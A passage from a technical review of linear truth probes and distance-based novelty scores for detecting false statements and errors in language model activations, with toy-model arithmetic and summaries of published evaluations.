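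Probes trained on city statements and their negations generalized better than probes trained on city statements alone. Most of the gain was on the negated translations, the set where truth and probability were most strongly opposed. So a probe can work on a new topic where probable text is mostly false, but it may need negated training examples, and it also needs a capable model. Probes transferred better on the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2 than on the 7-billion one. On the two larger models, probes trained on comparisons of numbers were more than 95% accurate on ordinary translations. Although the two topics are very different, this result does not separate truth from probability, because true translations are also probable.

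As a second control, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on likelihood directly. They had a model write 10,000 passages that made no factual claim, each ending in either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely. A probe trained to tell these endings apart was accurate on ordinary translations, as expected from the correlation of 0.95. On datasets where truth and probability were opposed, it did worse than chance. The truth probes therefore use information that this likelihood probe lacks.

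Their experiments on the model's behaviour are less decisive. They added a probe's direction to the activations of false translations and measured how far the model's verdict moved toward TRUE. On their scale, 0 means no change, and 1 means that the model became as confident in the false statements as it normally is in true ones. In LLaMA-2-13B, these were the effects of directions found by subtracting means:

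| Training data for the direction | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|
| City statements | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| City statements and negations | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 |

The likelihood direction had a large effect even though it was a poor guide to truth overall. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this may be because likelihood and truth are correlated in the translation data. The same experiment on negated translations would be a better test, since pushing toward "probable" and pushing toward "true" should then have opposite effects.

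The table also doesn't show how much the method matters. With city statements alone, the direction from logistic regression moved false statements by only 0.13, compared with 0.77 for the difference of means, although both classified translations about equally well. A probe that classifies well may therefore have found a direction that the model doesn't use.

The controls leave other explanations open. Marks and Tegmark used only simple, uncontroversial statements, so they could not distinguish "true" from "commonly believed" or "verifiable". They also chose only common Spanish words and cities with more than 500,000 inhabitants, so a model had probably seen a great deal about every subject. Randomly drawn wrong answers can also be easy to spot. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) used more plausible falsehoods and true-or-false statements generated by language models. It only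 partly confirmed earlier findings, and probes had difficulty generalizing to the model-generated statements.

### Minimal pairs and larger models

*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) controls for the familiarity of the subject in a different way, using a much larger dataset. The dataset has more than a million statements built from Wikidata5M, a collection of facts about people, places and other things. The statements come in minimal pairs, which differ only in the part that makes one true and the other false. For example, "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" is true, and "Bruce Darnell served in United States Marine Corps" is false.

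Both statements in a pair have the same subject and template. A score that depended only on how well known the subject was would be equal for both, so its AUROC over the whole dataset would be exactly 0.5. The false answer is also a true answer for some other subject, which limits, but does not eliminate, what a classifier can infer from the answer alone. Wu and Wei report that a classifier given single statements reached an AUROC of 0.85 on given names, where the true answer often resembles the subject's name, as in "The given name of Genichi Kawakami is Gen'ichi".

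The two statements in a minimal pair can still differ in how familiar their combination of subject and object is. In another pair, Katheryn Elizabeth Hudson (the singer Katy Perry) is married either to Russell Edward Brand (labelled true) or to Mitzi Green (labelled false). Many web pages mention Perry and Brand together, and presumably few mention Perry and Green. All 37 templates are affirmative, so the true statement will usually also be the more probable text. The pairs rule out the subject's familiarity as an explanation, but they keep the association between truth and probability that Marks and Tegmark reversed with negations.

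Wu and Wei trained probes on models of different sizes and measured error as 1 − AUROC, so 0.5 is guessing. They kept whole relations, such as marriage or military service, out of the training data and used them for testing. Their more elaborate probe, which they call CC++, reads every layer and scores every token. With a million labels, its error on the Qwen2.5 family of models fell from 0.18 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.056 at 72 billion. The errors follow a power law:

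E(N) = 0.15 × N^(−0.22)

where N is the number of parameters in billions. Each doubling of the model's size multiplies the error by about 0.86. In four other model families, the factor ranged from 0.76 to 0.93.

Larger models also need fewer labels. With D labels, the error is approximately

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B / (B + D√N)

where B is about 3,400 for Qwen2.5. With no labels, the fraction is 1 and the error is 0.5. As labels accumulate, the fraction shrinks toward 0 and the error approaches E(N). The smallest model needed about 8,200 labels to get halfway there, and the largest needed about 240.

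A simple linear probe on the last token followed the same power law in model size. The probe worked best at 64 to 80% of the model's depth and performed close to chance at the first layer. Replacing the weighted sum with a small neural network did not improve performance, which supports the idea that truth labels are linearly readable.

Larger models know more facts, which could explain the improvement with size even if their truth direction is no cleaner. A probe cannot recover the truth of a statement about someone the model has never learned about. The linear probe's error also fell during the pretraining of a single model, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3, from 0.286 after 10,000 steps to 0.151 at the end of the first stage. More exposure to facts would produce this drop, and so would a better representation of truth.

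Separate results for famous and obscure subjects would help to distinguish these explanations. Wu and Wei sampled subjects from ten bands of fame so that well-known ones would not dominate, but they do not report errors for each band. The nearest comparison comes from their dataset on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. In it, a user states a claim from one of the pairs, and the assistant agrees in the same words whether the claim is true or false. The dataset includes only facts that a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, had judged correctly in both the true and false versions.

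On these selected facts, the CC++ probe's error dropped to 0.05 for models of 14 billion parameters and above, lower than it ever got on the full set. This would be expected if truth is easier to read for facts that a model knows. But the format also differs, and the selection is a weak test of knowledge. A judge guessing at random would pass about a quarter of the pairs. This one passed roughly an eighth (71,708 of about 576,000), and some of those may have been lucky guesses.

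In the sycophancy dataset, too, a probe can get every example right while learning less than the label implies. The assistant always agrees, so the probe only has to classify the user's claim as true or false, which requires no signal of deference or dishonesty.

### One truth direction or many?

Researchers disagree about whether a single direction in a model's activations separates truth from falsehood on every subject. *Language Models Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2025) found that probes trained to detect errors in a model's answers generalized only between tasks that required similar skills. Armstrong and colleagues found that the directions for science questions, school subjects and popular misconceptions were nearly perpendicular in two small models. A direction learned on science questions helped with some school subjects but not with misconceptions.

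Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that general and specialised truth directions coexist. They collected true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds, and ethical judgements. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others but failed on two kinds of lie, sycophantic answers and statements made under an instruction to be dishonest. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one, so a general direction existed even though training on one dataset did not find it.

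To find specialised directions, Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all the datasets and removed its direction from the activations. They repeated this several times, then removed directions that only some of the datasets shared. New probes trained on the remaining activations were still accurate on their own kind of statement but close to chance on other kinds. An ordinary probe may mix general and specialised directions, in which case it will look like a general truth detector on some new datasets and a narrow one on others.

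Comparing probes by the angle between their weights can be misleading, because most directions in activation space hardly vary. Ying and colleagues found fewer than 100 effective dimensions in activations with 8,192 entries. They therefore weight the comparison by C, here the covariance of the test data:

similarity = aᵀCb / √(aᵀCa × bᵀCb)

where a and b are the weights of the two probes. Take a = (1, 3) and b = (1, −3). The ordinary cosine similarity is −0.8, so the probes appear to be nearly opposed. If the data have variances of 9 and 0.01, however, the weighted similarity is about 0.98. The probes disagree only about a direction in which activations barely differ, so they classify almost everything alike.

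Across pairs of datasets, this measure accounted for 98% of the variation in how well a probe trained on one dataset worked on the other, while ordinary cosine similarity accounted for 56%. The near-perpendicular directions that Armstrong and colleagues found are therefore weak evidence for separate notions of truth. The failure of those directions to transfer is better evidence, though it may only mean that the training set was too narrow to reveal the general direction.

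The general direction may be useful for detection without being part of how the model chooses its answers. Ying and colleagues pushed activations along different truth directions while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct processed factual questions. Most of the specialised directions slightly raised the probability of correct answers relative to incorrect ones, while the general direction slightly lowered it. However, the general direction had been trained partly on sycophancy, which these questions did not involve.

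### Do activations hold more than the output?

A probe is most valuable if it can recover information that the model's output does not already provide. Armstrong and colleagues argued that a probe can do this, reporting that their direction detected incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.578 for the log probability of the answer's text. But log probability is a weak way to read the output, because it depends on the answer's length and phrasing as well as its correctness. Their direction also had the benefit of fifty labelled examples.

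Researchers can instead show the model its own answer and measure the probability it assigns to the answer being correct. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.84 for this method across eight settings. The probe on the activations did worse, at 0.58 to 0.72. Asking the model to write its confidence as a number from 0 to 100 gave only 0.50 to 0.59, so its stated confidence left out most of the useful information in its output probabilities.

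In the same study, the average failure rate of five other models on the same question predicted the model's failures even better, with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93. This predictor used neither the model's activations nor its output. Much of what a probe detects could therefore be how hard a question is for language models in general. Questions about rare facts are hard for them, so an error probe can partly be detecting obscure subjects.

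Visible features of an answer can also account for a probe's success. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that ten simple features of the answer's text matched or beat probes when models generated their own answers. To remove these clues, the researchers built a task in which an ant follows a list of moves on a grid and the model judges a proposed final position. The wrong positions were the correct endpoints of other paths, so the position alone did not reveal whether it was correct.

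On long paths, the probe's AUROC was 0.58, compared with 0.54 for the model's output scores, which the researchers treat as essentially no difference. On short paths, which the model could partly work out, the probe reached 0.70 and the output scores 0.59. So activations can show a model's verdict more clearly than its output does, but the 2026 comparisons suggest that they usually add little to a careful reading of the output.

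A small average advantage for probes could still matter if it came from errors a model makes confidently, since a check on the output is likely to miss those. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) compares probes with output confidence on the half of the statements about which each model is most confident. It concludes that probes are worth using where a model is confidently wrong often enough for the difference to matter.

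## When could a distance score separate true from false in principle?

A truth probe measures an activation along one direction, while a distance score adds up its offsets in every direction. A toy model, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic rather than measured in any language model, shows how much this matters.

### Two clouds

Suppose that activations have d entries, and that true statements form one Gaussian cloud and false statements another, each with a variance of 1 in every direction. On one axis, the truth axis, the true cloud's mean is 1.5 and the false cloud's mean is −1.5. Both means are 0 on every other axis.

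A linear probe uses only the position on the truth axis. The difference between the positions of a random true statement and a random false one has a mean of 3 and a variance of 1 + 1 = 2. The true statement therefore scores higher with probability Φ(3/√2), or about 0.98, where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. This probability is the probe's AUROC, and it is the same for any d.

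If the distance is computed without labels and the reference set is half true and half false, the mean of the set is the midpoint between the clouds. The clouds are mirror images around that point, so true and false statements have exactly the same distribution of distances from it. The AUROC is therefore 0.5, even though the clouds barely overlap along the truth axis.

A reference set of only true statements does better. Its mean is the true mean, and the squared distance from there is a sum of d squared offsets. For a true statement, each squared offset has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2, so the sum has a mean of d and a variance of 2d. For a false statement, the offset along the truth axis centres on 3 instead of 0. This adds 3² = 9 to the mean and 4 × 9 = 36 to the variance, which gives d + 9 and 2d + 36. Treating both sums as roughly normal,

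AUROC ≈ Φ(9 / √(4d + 36))

| Dimensions, d | AUROC of distance from the true mean |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 0.56 |
| 4,096 | 0.53 |

The normal approximation is rough at d = 10, where the exact value is 0.86. The truth axis always contributes 9, but the random variation from all the other axes grows with d. With 1,000 dimensions, the means would have to be about 12 apart for distance to match the probe. Mahalanobis distance has the same problem, because the variance within each cloud is already 1 in every direction, so rescaling changes nothing.

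Distance measures how common an activation is, but separating true statements from false ones depends on the ratio of its frequency among true statements to its frequency among false ones. In the toy model, the logarithm of that ratio is 3x, where x is the position on the truth axis, and no other axis affects it. For the same reason, a more accurate model of familiar data can be worse at detecting novelty, as Li and colleagues showed.

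### Adding novelty

If a true statement has unfamiliar content that moves its activation by 10 along an axis perpendicular to the truth axis, its squared distance from the true mean has a mean of d + 100 and a variance of 2d + 400. For a familiar falsehood, the mean is still d + 9 and the variance 2d + 36. The means differ by 91 and the variances add up to 4d + 436, so with d = 1,000 the unfamiliar truth is farther from the true mean than the familiar falsehood with probability Φ(91/66.6), or about 91%.

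That happens even though the reference set contains only true statements. Fewer dimensions don't help either. With d = 10, distance separated familiar truths from familiar falsehoods fairly well, but it would rank the novel truth as farther away than a familiar falsehood almost every time. The shift doesn't affect the probe, which still ranks the novel truth above a familiar falsehood 98% of the time.

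The probe loses this protection if the shift is not perpendicular to the truth axis. Suppose the 10-unit shift includes 3 units toward the false end of that axis, which takes a tilt of only about 17 degrees from perpendicular. Novel truths then fall where familiar falsehoods do on the axis, and the probe can't tell the two apart. If novel falsehoods move by the same amount, the probe still ranks novel truths above novel falsehoods with an AUROC of 0.98. But a threshold set halfway between the familiar truths and familiar falsehoods would classify about 93% of novel truths as false.

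The same tilt gives the distance score some information about truth. With a perpendicular shift and d = 1,000, distance from the true mean separates novel truths from novel falsehoods with an AUROC of 0.55. Tilting the shift toward the false side raises the AUROC to 0.65, because the two offsets of a novel falsehood partly add up. Tilting it equally far toward the true side lowers the AUROC to 0.45, because the two offsets partly cancel. Someone using the score without labels would not know which case applied.

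In real models, a change of wording can do more than move the clouds of true and false statements together. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, computed a truth direction from affirmative statements in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. It separated other affirmative truths from falsehoods with an AUROC of 0.981, but on negated statements the AUROC was 0.079, meaning that it usually ranked falsehoods above truths. Moving both clouds by the same amount can't explain this reversal, because it would leave their order unchanged. The truth direction itself had turned, with a cosine similarity of −0.415 between the affirmative and negated versions.

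*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) also finds that truth directions change with the layer, the type of task and the instructions in the prompt. The toy model's single fixed axis therefore makes the probe's task easier than it would be in a real LLM.

### When the mix of statements creates the signal

A distance score can look like a truth detector because of the statements a researcher happens to test it on. Here is an invented test set of 2,000:

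| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 800 | 200 |
| Novel | 300 | 700 |

A detector that flags every novel statement and nothing else would have an AUROC of about 0.75 on this set. The set contains 1,100 × 900 = 990,000 pairs of one true and one false statement. The detector correctly ranks the 800 × 700 = 560,000 pairs with a familiar truth and a novel falsehood, and incorrectly ranks the 300 × 200 = 60,000 pairs with a novel truth and a familiar falsehood. The other 370,000 pairs are ties, which count as half, so the AUROC is (560,000 + 185,000) / 990,000. Within each group, familiar or novel, all statements get the same score, so the AUROC is 0.5.

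If the mix is reversed, 200 of the familiar statements are true and 800 false, while 700 of the novel ones are true and 300 false. The same detector, applied to the same language model, then has an AUROC of about 0.25.

Pooling familiar and novel statements can also hide a real signal. Suppose a score gives 1 to familiar truths, 2 to familiar falsehoods, 3 to novel truths and 4 to novel falsehoods, and the test set contains equal numbers of each. The score separates true from false perfectly among familiar statements and among novel ones. Over the whole set, it gets one of the four true-false pairings wrong, because novel truths score higher than familiar falsehoods, and the AUROC is again 0.75. We therefore can't tell from the AUROC alone whether a score carries no information about truth or separates true from false perfectly at every level of novelty.

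This problem also arises with medical diagnostic tests. Janes and Pepe (2006), in *Adjusting for Covariate Effects on Classification Accuracy Using the Covariate-Adjusted ROC Curve*, use the example of PSA, a blood marker for prostate cancer. Men with the cancer tend to be older, and older men tend to have higher PSA levels, so part of the marker's apparent accuracy in a pooled analysis comes from age. Janes, Longton and Pepe (2009), in *Accommodating covariates in receiver operating characteristic analysis*, simulated a marker that was equally accurate at two medical centres but gave higher readings at one of them. Pooling the data overstated the marker's accuracy when 83% of people at the centre with higher readings had the disease, compared with 36% at the other, and understated it when the share was 50% at both.

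Something similar happens in tests of language models. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) tried to predict whether LLaMA-3-8B would answer a question correctly, using only the question's text and a separate text encoder with 22.7 million parameters. On ParaRel, a set of factual questions, the predictor reached an AUROC of 0.83, largely because LLaMA did far better in some domains than in others. When the test questions came from domains absent from the predictor's training set, its AUROC fell to 0.58.

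A probe on LLaMA's own activations also dropped, from 0.89 to 0.70, so truth probes benefit from the mix too. The answer keys may account for part of the difference between domains. Seo and colleagues mention datasets that list only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, which would count "mathematics" as an error.

### Three routes from distance to truth

Choosing the reference set by correctness is one way to make distance track truth. In the toy model, replacing the mixed reference set with true statements raised the AUROC from 0.5 to 0.56 at d = 1,000. Subtracting the squared distance to the false mean from the squared distance to the true mean cancelled the offsets on the irrelevant axes and raised the AUROC to 0.98, but the resulting score is the linear probe again and needs labels for both classes.

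Guérin and colleagues recommend a milder version of this for image classifiers. They remove the training images that the classifier gets wrong, then fit a novelty detector to the rest, and report that this produces better error monitors. They reason that a misclassified image probably has an activation unlike those of its class, so the detector should not learn to accept it.

A reference set can also happen to contain mostly true statements. If 90% of the set is true, its mean lies close to the mean of true statements, and the AUROC at d = 1,000 is about 0.545, even if nobody has labelled the statements. If 90% is false, the AUROC is about 0.455. The effect is small in both cases, and its direction depends on what is in the set.

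Distance can also track truth because novelty and error are correlated, as in the first mix of 2,000 statements. The correlation may be real and useful, since models make more mistakes about rare facts. A monitor that relies on it will work as long as the mix of statements stays roughly the same.

Such a correlation could also arise inside the model if false statements were more scattered than true ones, which is plausible because a question with one right answer usually has many wrong ones. The toy model excludes this possibility by giving both clouds the same spread. If the false cloud had a variance of 1.1 in every direction instead of 1, distance from the midpoint would reach an AUROC of 0.93 at d = 1,000, because small differences add up over many dimensions. If the true cloud were the wider one, the AUROC would be 0.07. The symmetry argument therefore shows that a gap between the means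 is not enough for distance to work, but it doesn't prove that distance must fail in a real model.

The remaining option is to measure distance only along the truth direction. In the toy model, squared distance from the true mean along that direction has an AUROC of 0.97. This is slightly lower than the probe's AUROC because the distance is also large for statements unusually far out on the true side.

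The truth axis is hard to find without labels. If the statements are all familiar, half true and half false, it is the direction of greatest variance, since the variance is 1 + 1.5² = 3.25 along the truth axis and 1 along every other. But if half of the statements are novel and have moved by 10 along a novelty axis, the variance along that axis is 1 + 5² = 26, which makes it the direction of greatest variance instead.

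Vicidomini found a related problem with negation. The method takes pairs of sentences that differ in truth, subtracts one activation from the other, and finds the dominant direction among the differences. It doesn't require labels showing which sentence is true, because swapping the two only reverses the sign of the difference. But when the pairs included both affirmative and negated sentences, the dominant direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.157 to the general truth direction, compared with 0.959 to the direction along which true and false sentences switch positions under negation.

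Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, instead use directions that the model already has. The output layer holds one weight vector for each token in the vocabulary and computes that token's logit from it. For the chosen token and any alternative, the distance from the activation to the point where the alternative would win is approximately

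distance = (logit of chosen token − logit of alternative) / length of (chosen weights − alternative weights)

If the chosen token leads by 6 and the two weight vectors are 2 apart, the distance is 3. A small distance means a slight change in the activation would change the token. Liu and colleagues rescale these distances, average them over the most likely alternatives and over the whole response, and treat a low average as a sign of error.

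The score comes from research on novelty detection, but it measures how far an activation lies from the boundaries where the model would choose a different word, rather than how far it lies from the training data. It can track truth to the extent that activations lie closer to these boundaries when the model is wrong. If a model has learned a falsehood well, the activation may lie far from every boundary, and the falsehood would then get a safe score.

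### Comparing at matched novelty

We have to compare equally novel true and false statements to find out whether distance carries information about truth beyond novelty. For each false statement, we compute the share of equally novel true statements that have a lower distance score, and average these shares over all the false statements. Janes and colleagues call this average a covariate-adjusted AUC. Here it is the chance that a random false statement scores higher than a random true statement of the same novelty. It is 0.5 in both mixes for the detector that flags everything novel, and 1 for the score that runs from 1 to 4.

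Even in a balanced dataset, true and false statements have to be compared within each level of novelty. Janes and Pepe warn that researchers who match their cases and controls but then pool them will underestimate a marker's accuracy. With the score from 1 to 4, for example, the pooled AUROC was 0.75 instead of 1, even though all four groups were the same size.

If novelty is continuous, few pairs will match on it exactly. White and Rapsomaniki (2014), in *Covariate-adjusted measures of discrimination for survival data*, handle the same problem with age in medical risk scores. They first estimate each person's expected risk score from age alone. They then model how often pairs are ranked correctly depending on the gap between their expected scores, giving more weight to pairs with small gaps. Their result is the model's estimate for a gap of zero.

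They applied such adjustments to 82 studies of heart disease and stroke, with 349,137 participants. The risk model had looked more accurate in studies with a wider spread of ages, but that association was no longer significant after adjustment. By the same logic, a distance score could look better on one test set than on another merely because the first set's statements vary more in novelty.

True and false statements must be matched on a measure of novelty other than the distance score being tested. If they were matched on the score itself, every pair would tie and the AUROC would be 0.5, even if the score did carry information about truth. Matching on perplexity is also risky. True statements tend to be more probable, so it could remove part of the difference the test is meant to detect. How often a subject appears in the training text is a safer measure, though it misses unfamiliar wording.

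In some datasets, true and false statements are already about equally familiar to the model. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) estimates familiarity from the probability a model assigns to the tokens for a statement's object. For statements about where cities are located, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 0.236 on true statements, 0.229 on false ones and about 0.02 on synthetic ones. The match was looser for Llama-3.2-3B, which averaged 0.216 on true statements and 0.252 on false ones. Equal averages don't guarantee that individual statements match, so the comparison would still have to pair true and false statements by familiarity.

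Researchers should also report the result at each level of novelty, because an average can hide opposite effects. When the toy model's novelty shift tilts toward the true side, distance from the true mean has an AUROC of 0.56 among familiar statements and 0.45 among novel ones, which average to about 0.5 with equal weights.

True and false answers matched on novelty can still differ in other ways that reveal which is which. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) examined six datasets for detecting false answers and found that four put both the correct and the false answer in the prompt. On one of those four, HaluEval, a baseline that only compared the words of the answers, with no access to a model, reached an AUROC of 0.98. It scored about 0.5 on the two datasets in which models wrote their answers freely. A distance score that passes the matched comparison should therefore also be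 tested against a baseline that uses only the text, and should have to beat it.

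## How well does distance predict correctness when it is tested?

Researchers usually test a distance score by pooling a model's answers and checking whether the ones with low scores are better. They rarely compare answers to equally novel inputs, so a good result may come from the mix of familiar and novel inputs in the pool.

### Poor summaries of unfamiliar texts

Ren, Luo and colleagues found that the distances they used to detect novel inputs also helped predict poor output, but mainly when the inputs came from different sources. Their summarisation model was trained on BBC articles. Crowd workers rated its summaries of BBC articles, CNN and Daily Mail articles, Reddit posts and chat conversations on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers measured translation quality with BLEURT, an automatic metric. They then compared each distance with output quality using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if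 two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Score | Summaries, BBC only | Summaries, all sources | Translations, familiar source | Translations, all sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative Mahalanobis, input | 0.015 | 0.336 | 0.147 | 0.195 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, output | 0.053 | 0.385 | 0.086 | 0.170 |
| Perplexity of the output | 0.256 | 0.300 | 0.309 | 0.286 |
| Perplexity and output distance together | 0.250 | 0.415 | 0.323 | 0.356 |

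Among BBC articles, distance had almost no relation to the quality of the summary. Across all four sources combined, it predicted quality better than perplexity did. The model summarised chats and Reddit posts badly, and distance easily separates those from news. Distance could therefore predict quality across the combined sources without distinguishing a good summary from a bad one of the same kind of text. Perplexity was most useful on familiar texts, and its τ fell from 0.256 on BBC articles to 0.068 on chats.

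For legal texts, distance predicted translation quality better than the researchers' labels did. The researchers included these texts in the translation test as a novel source, but the texts shared more vocabulary with the training data than any other test set did. They were closer to the training data by relative Mahalanobis distance than ordinary test sentences were, and the model translated them well.

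These tests measured general quality rather than truth. A well-written summary with one wrong date might still get a high rating.

### Rejecting the most distant answers

Vazhentsev and colleagues tested distance on two general-purpose models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Three of their eleven datasets consist of summarization tasks, and the other eight contain questions about medicine, science, arithmetic, trivia and other subjects. One of the eight is TruthfulQA, whose questions many people answer with a popular misconception. For arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, they recorded whether the answer was right. For the rest, they measured agreement with a reference text, using word overlap or AlignScore, a trained model that estimates whether one text supports another.

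They report the prediction rejection ratio, which measures how much a score helps someone who discards the most suspicious answers. The answers are ranked by the score and discarded one at a time, and the average quality of the remaining answers is plotted at each step. If A is the area under that curve,

PRR = (A for the score − A for random rejection) / (A for perfect rejection − A for random rejection)

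Random rejection gives 0, perfect rejection gives 1, and a negative value means that the score is worse than discarding answers at random.

If a model gives two right answers and two wrong ones, a score might rank them wrong, right, wrong, right, from most to least suspicious. When the most suspicious answers are rejected one at a time, accuracy on the remaining four, three, two and one answers is 1/2, 2/3, 1/2 and 1, which averages 0.667. Perfect rejection would average 0.792 and random rejection 0.5. The PRR is the score's gain over random rejection divided by the gain from perfect rejection, which is 0.167/0.292, or about 0.57. The same ranking has an AUROC of 0.75, so PRR and AUROC values are not comparable.

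When Vazhentsev and colleagues averaged each answer's activations and measured the Mahalanobis distance of the average, the PRR was close to or below zero on most datasets. Relative Mahalanobis distance and a more robust estimate of the covariance had the same problem. These distances carried a clear signal only on the arithmetic problems, where they did no better than the probability the model had assigned to its answer. Using activations from other layers did not help.

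Measuring each token's distance and then averaging the distances worked better than averaging the activations first on every dataset except SAMSum, the chat conversations, where all versions performed about equally well. Averaging the activations first can hide unusual tokens, because they can average out to an ordinary activation, as in the two-token example from Hofmann and colleagues. Using token activations also provides far more data for estimating the covariance matrix. Two thousand answers may give tens of thousands of token activations but only two thousand averaged ones, which are too few to estimate the matrix when each activation has 4,096 entries.

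### What the correctness labels add

The token-level distances worked best when Vazhentsev and colleagues fitted the mean and covariance only to tokens from good answers. They kept answers that matched the reference exactly for datasets with short or exact answers, and answers with an AlignScore above 0.3 for the others. This selection consistently improved the results, and it raised the PRR by 0.2 to 0.3 on TruthfulQA and MedQUAD, a set of medical questions.

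That comparison changes only the reference set and keeps the model and distance formula the same, so it isolates the effect of using labels to choose the reference. The gain is large for a method that uses labels only for that choice. The same change helped only slightly in the toy model, which may be because real correct answers also differ from incorrect ones in how widely they scatter.

The full method uses the labels again. It has four steps:

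1. Compute the average token distance at every layer, which gives one number per layer for each answer.
2. Compress these numbers to 10 principal components.
3. Train a linear regression to predict the answer's quality from the components.
4. Optionally, give the regression the probability of the whole answer as another input.

The researchers fit the distances on one part of the training data and the regression on another, then refit the distances on the full training set.

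The regression uses labelled answers to set the sign of each layer's weight, so it can account for a layer where correct answers lie farther out than incorrect ones. Using a distance score without labels requires choosing in advance whether a larger distance indicates a correct or an incorrect answer.

These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on the five datasets that the researchers also used to test transfer. They measured quality by accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and by AlignScore on the other four. The distances are relative Mahalanobis distances.

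| Dataset | Probability alone | Trained distances | Both | Both, trained only on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQUAD | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| SAMSum | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| SciQ | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| MMLU | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

When trained and tested on the same dataset, the distances alone beat output probability on three of the five datasets. Adding probability improved results on all but SciQ, with the largest gain on MMLU, from 0.50 to 0.82, so the two inputs carried partly different information. On summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, which are not in the table, the combination reached a PRR of only 0.02 when correctness was scored with AlignScore, compared with 0.24 for perplexity.

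The last column gives the method's results on each dataset after training only on the others, with 400 examples from each. The average over the five datasets fell from 0.54 to 0.40, while output probability, which needs no training, averaged 0.37. On TruthfulQA and MedQUAD, where choosing the reference by correctness had helped most, the combined method now did worse than output probability alone.

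Vazhentsev and colleagues also tried a hybrid that combines the trained distance score with output probability by a separate rule instead of a single regression. It transferred better and had the best average rank of all the methods tested on unseen datasets. But on MedQUAD, SAMSum and TruthfulQA, its PRR by AlignScore was within about 0.01 of probability alone, so the distances added almost nothing there. Adding them raised the PRR from 0.58 to 0.64 on SciQ and from 0.41 to 0.77 on MMLU.

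The MMLU result is the best evidence in this study that distances can help on an unseen task, since none of the training datasets was multiple-choice. It does not show that the distances detect truth, because MMLU mixes subjects of varying difficulty, and a score that separated the harder subjects from the easier ones would do well on it.

Distances did transfer better to other datasets than the activations themselves. The comparison was with SAPLMA, the small neural network that Azaria and Mitchell trained to predict truth directly from activations. SAPLMA's PRR on MMLU was 0.48 when it was trained on that dataset and about −0.10 when it was trained on the others. Distances may transfer better because reducing each layer to a single number discards much of what is specific to one dataset.

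In a separate test, the researchers looked for false claims within longer texts by Mistral 7B. The trained distances had an AUROC of 0.65. A method based on output probabilities, which checks whether the model's alternative words would have changed a claim's meaning, reached 0.72, and a hybrid of the two reached 0.75. Distances are also quick to compute. The combined methods added 5 to 8% to the running time, while methods that generate several answers and compare them added more than 300%.

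### A test of 46 scores

Distance did much worse in a broader comparison, *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026). The study tested 46 scores on two versions of Llama 2 and one of Mistral 7B. It used these older open models because human annotators had already marked the unsupported passages in a set of the models' responses.

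The four tasks had different definitions of error. In RAGTruth, the annotated set, a response was wrong if it contained anything that the supplied documents did not support, even if it was true. The second task asked for short facts from Wikipedia, and the third for long answers about Wikipedia topics. The last asked about things that do not exist, and the model was wrong if it accepted that they did. These are the AUROCs for detecting errors, averaged over the three models:

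| Score | RAGTruth | Short facts | Long answers | Invented things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Probability of the response | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Number of tokens | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.70 |

Both distances ranked among the five worst scores in 10 of the 12 combinations of task and model. Agnimo and colleagues suggest this is because the same model produces both hallucinated and accurate responses, so the activations for a hallucinated response need not be unusual.

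That explains an AUROC near 0.5, but not one of 0.27, which means responses with errors were usually closer to the centre than responses without them. Reversing the Mahalanobis score would give 0.73 on RAGTruth, higher than any of the 46 scores achieved, but still 0.50 on short facts. Someone without labels would not know whether to reverse it.

Length may explain part of the reversal. On RAGTruth, the larger Llama model made errors in 27% of its shortest fifth of responses and 85% of its longest fifth. The researchers averaged activations over all of a response's tokens, and an average over more tokens tends to lie closer to the overall mean. If tokens varied independently, an average over 400 of them would have a quarter of the squared distance of an average over 100. Long responses would then look more typical while also containing more errors. This can't be the whole explanation, because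 length didn't predict errors in the long-answer task, and distance still scored 0.40 there.

The way the distances were fitted may also have weakened them. Each reference set came from 1,000 training examples, with one averaged activation per response, while each activation had at least 4,096 entries. Averaging the percentile ranks of Mahalanobis distance and perplexity gave the same AUROCs, to two decimal places, as perplexity alone on all four tasks. This would happen if almost every test response were farther out than every reference response, because almost all of them would then have the same percentile rank for distance. The study is therefore good evidence against using whole-response distances in this standard form, but weaker evidence about token-level distances or larger reference sets.

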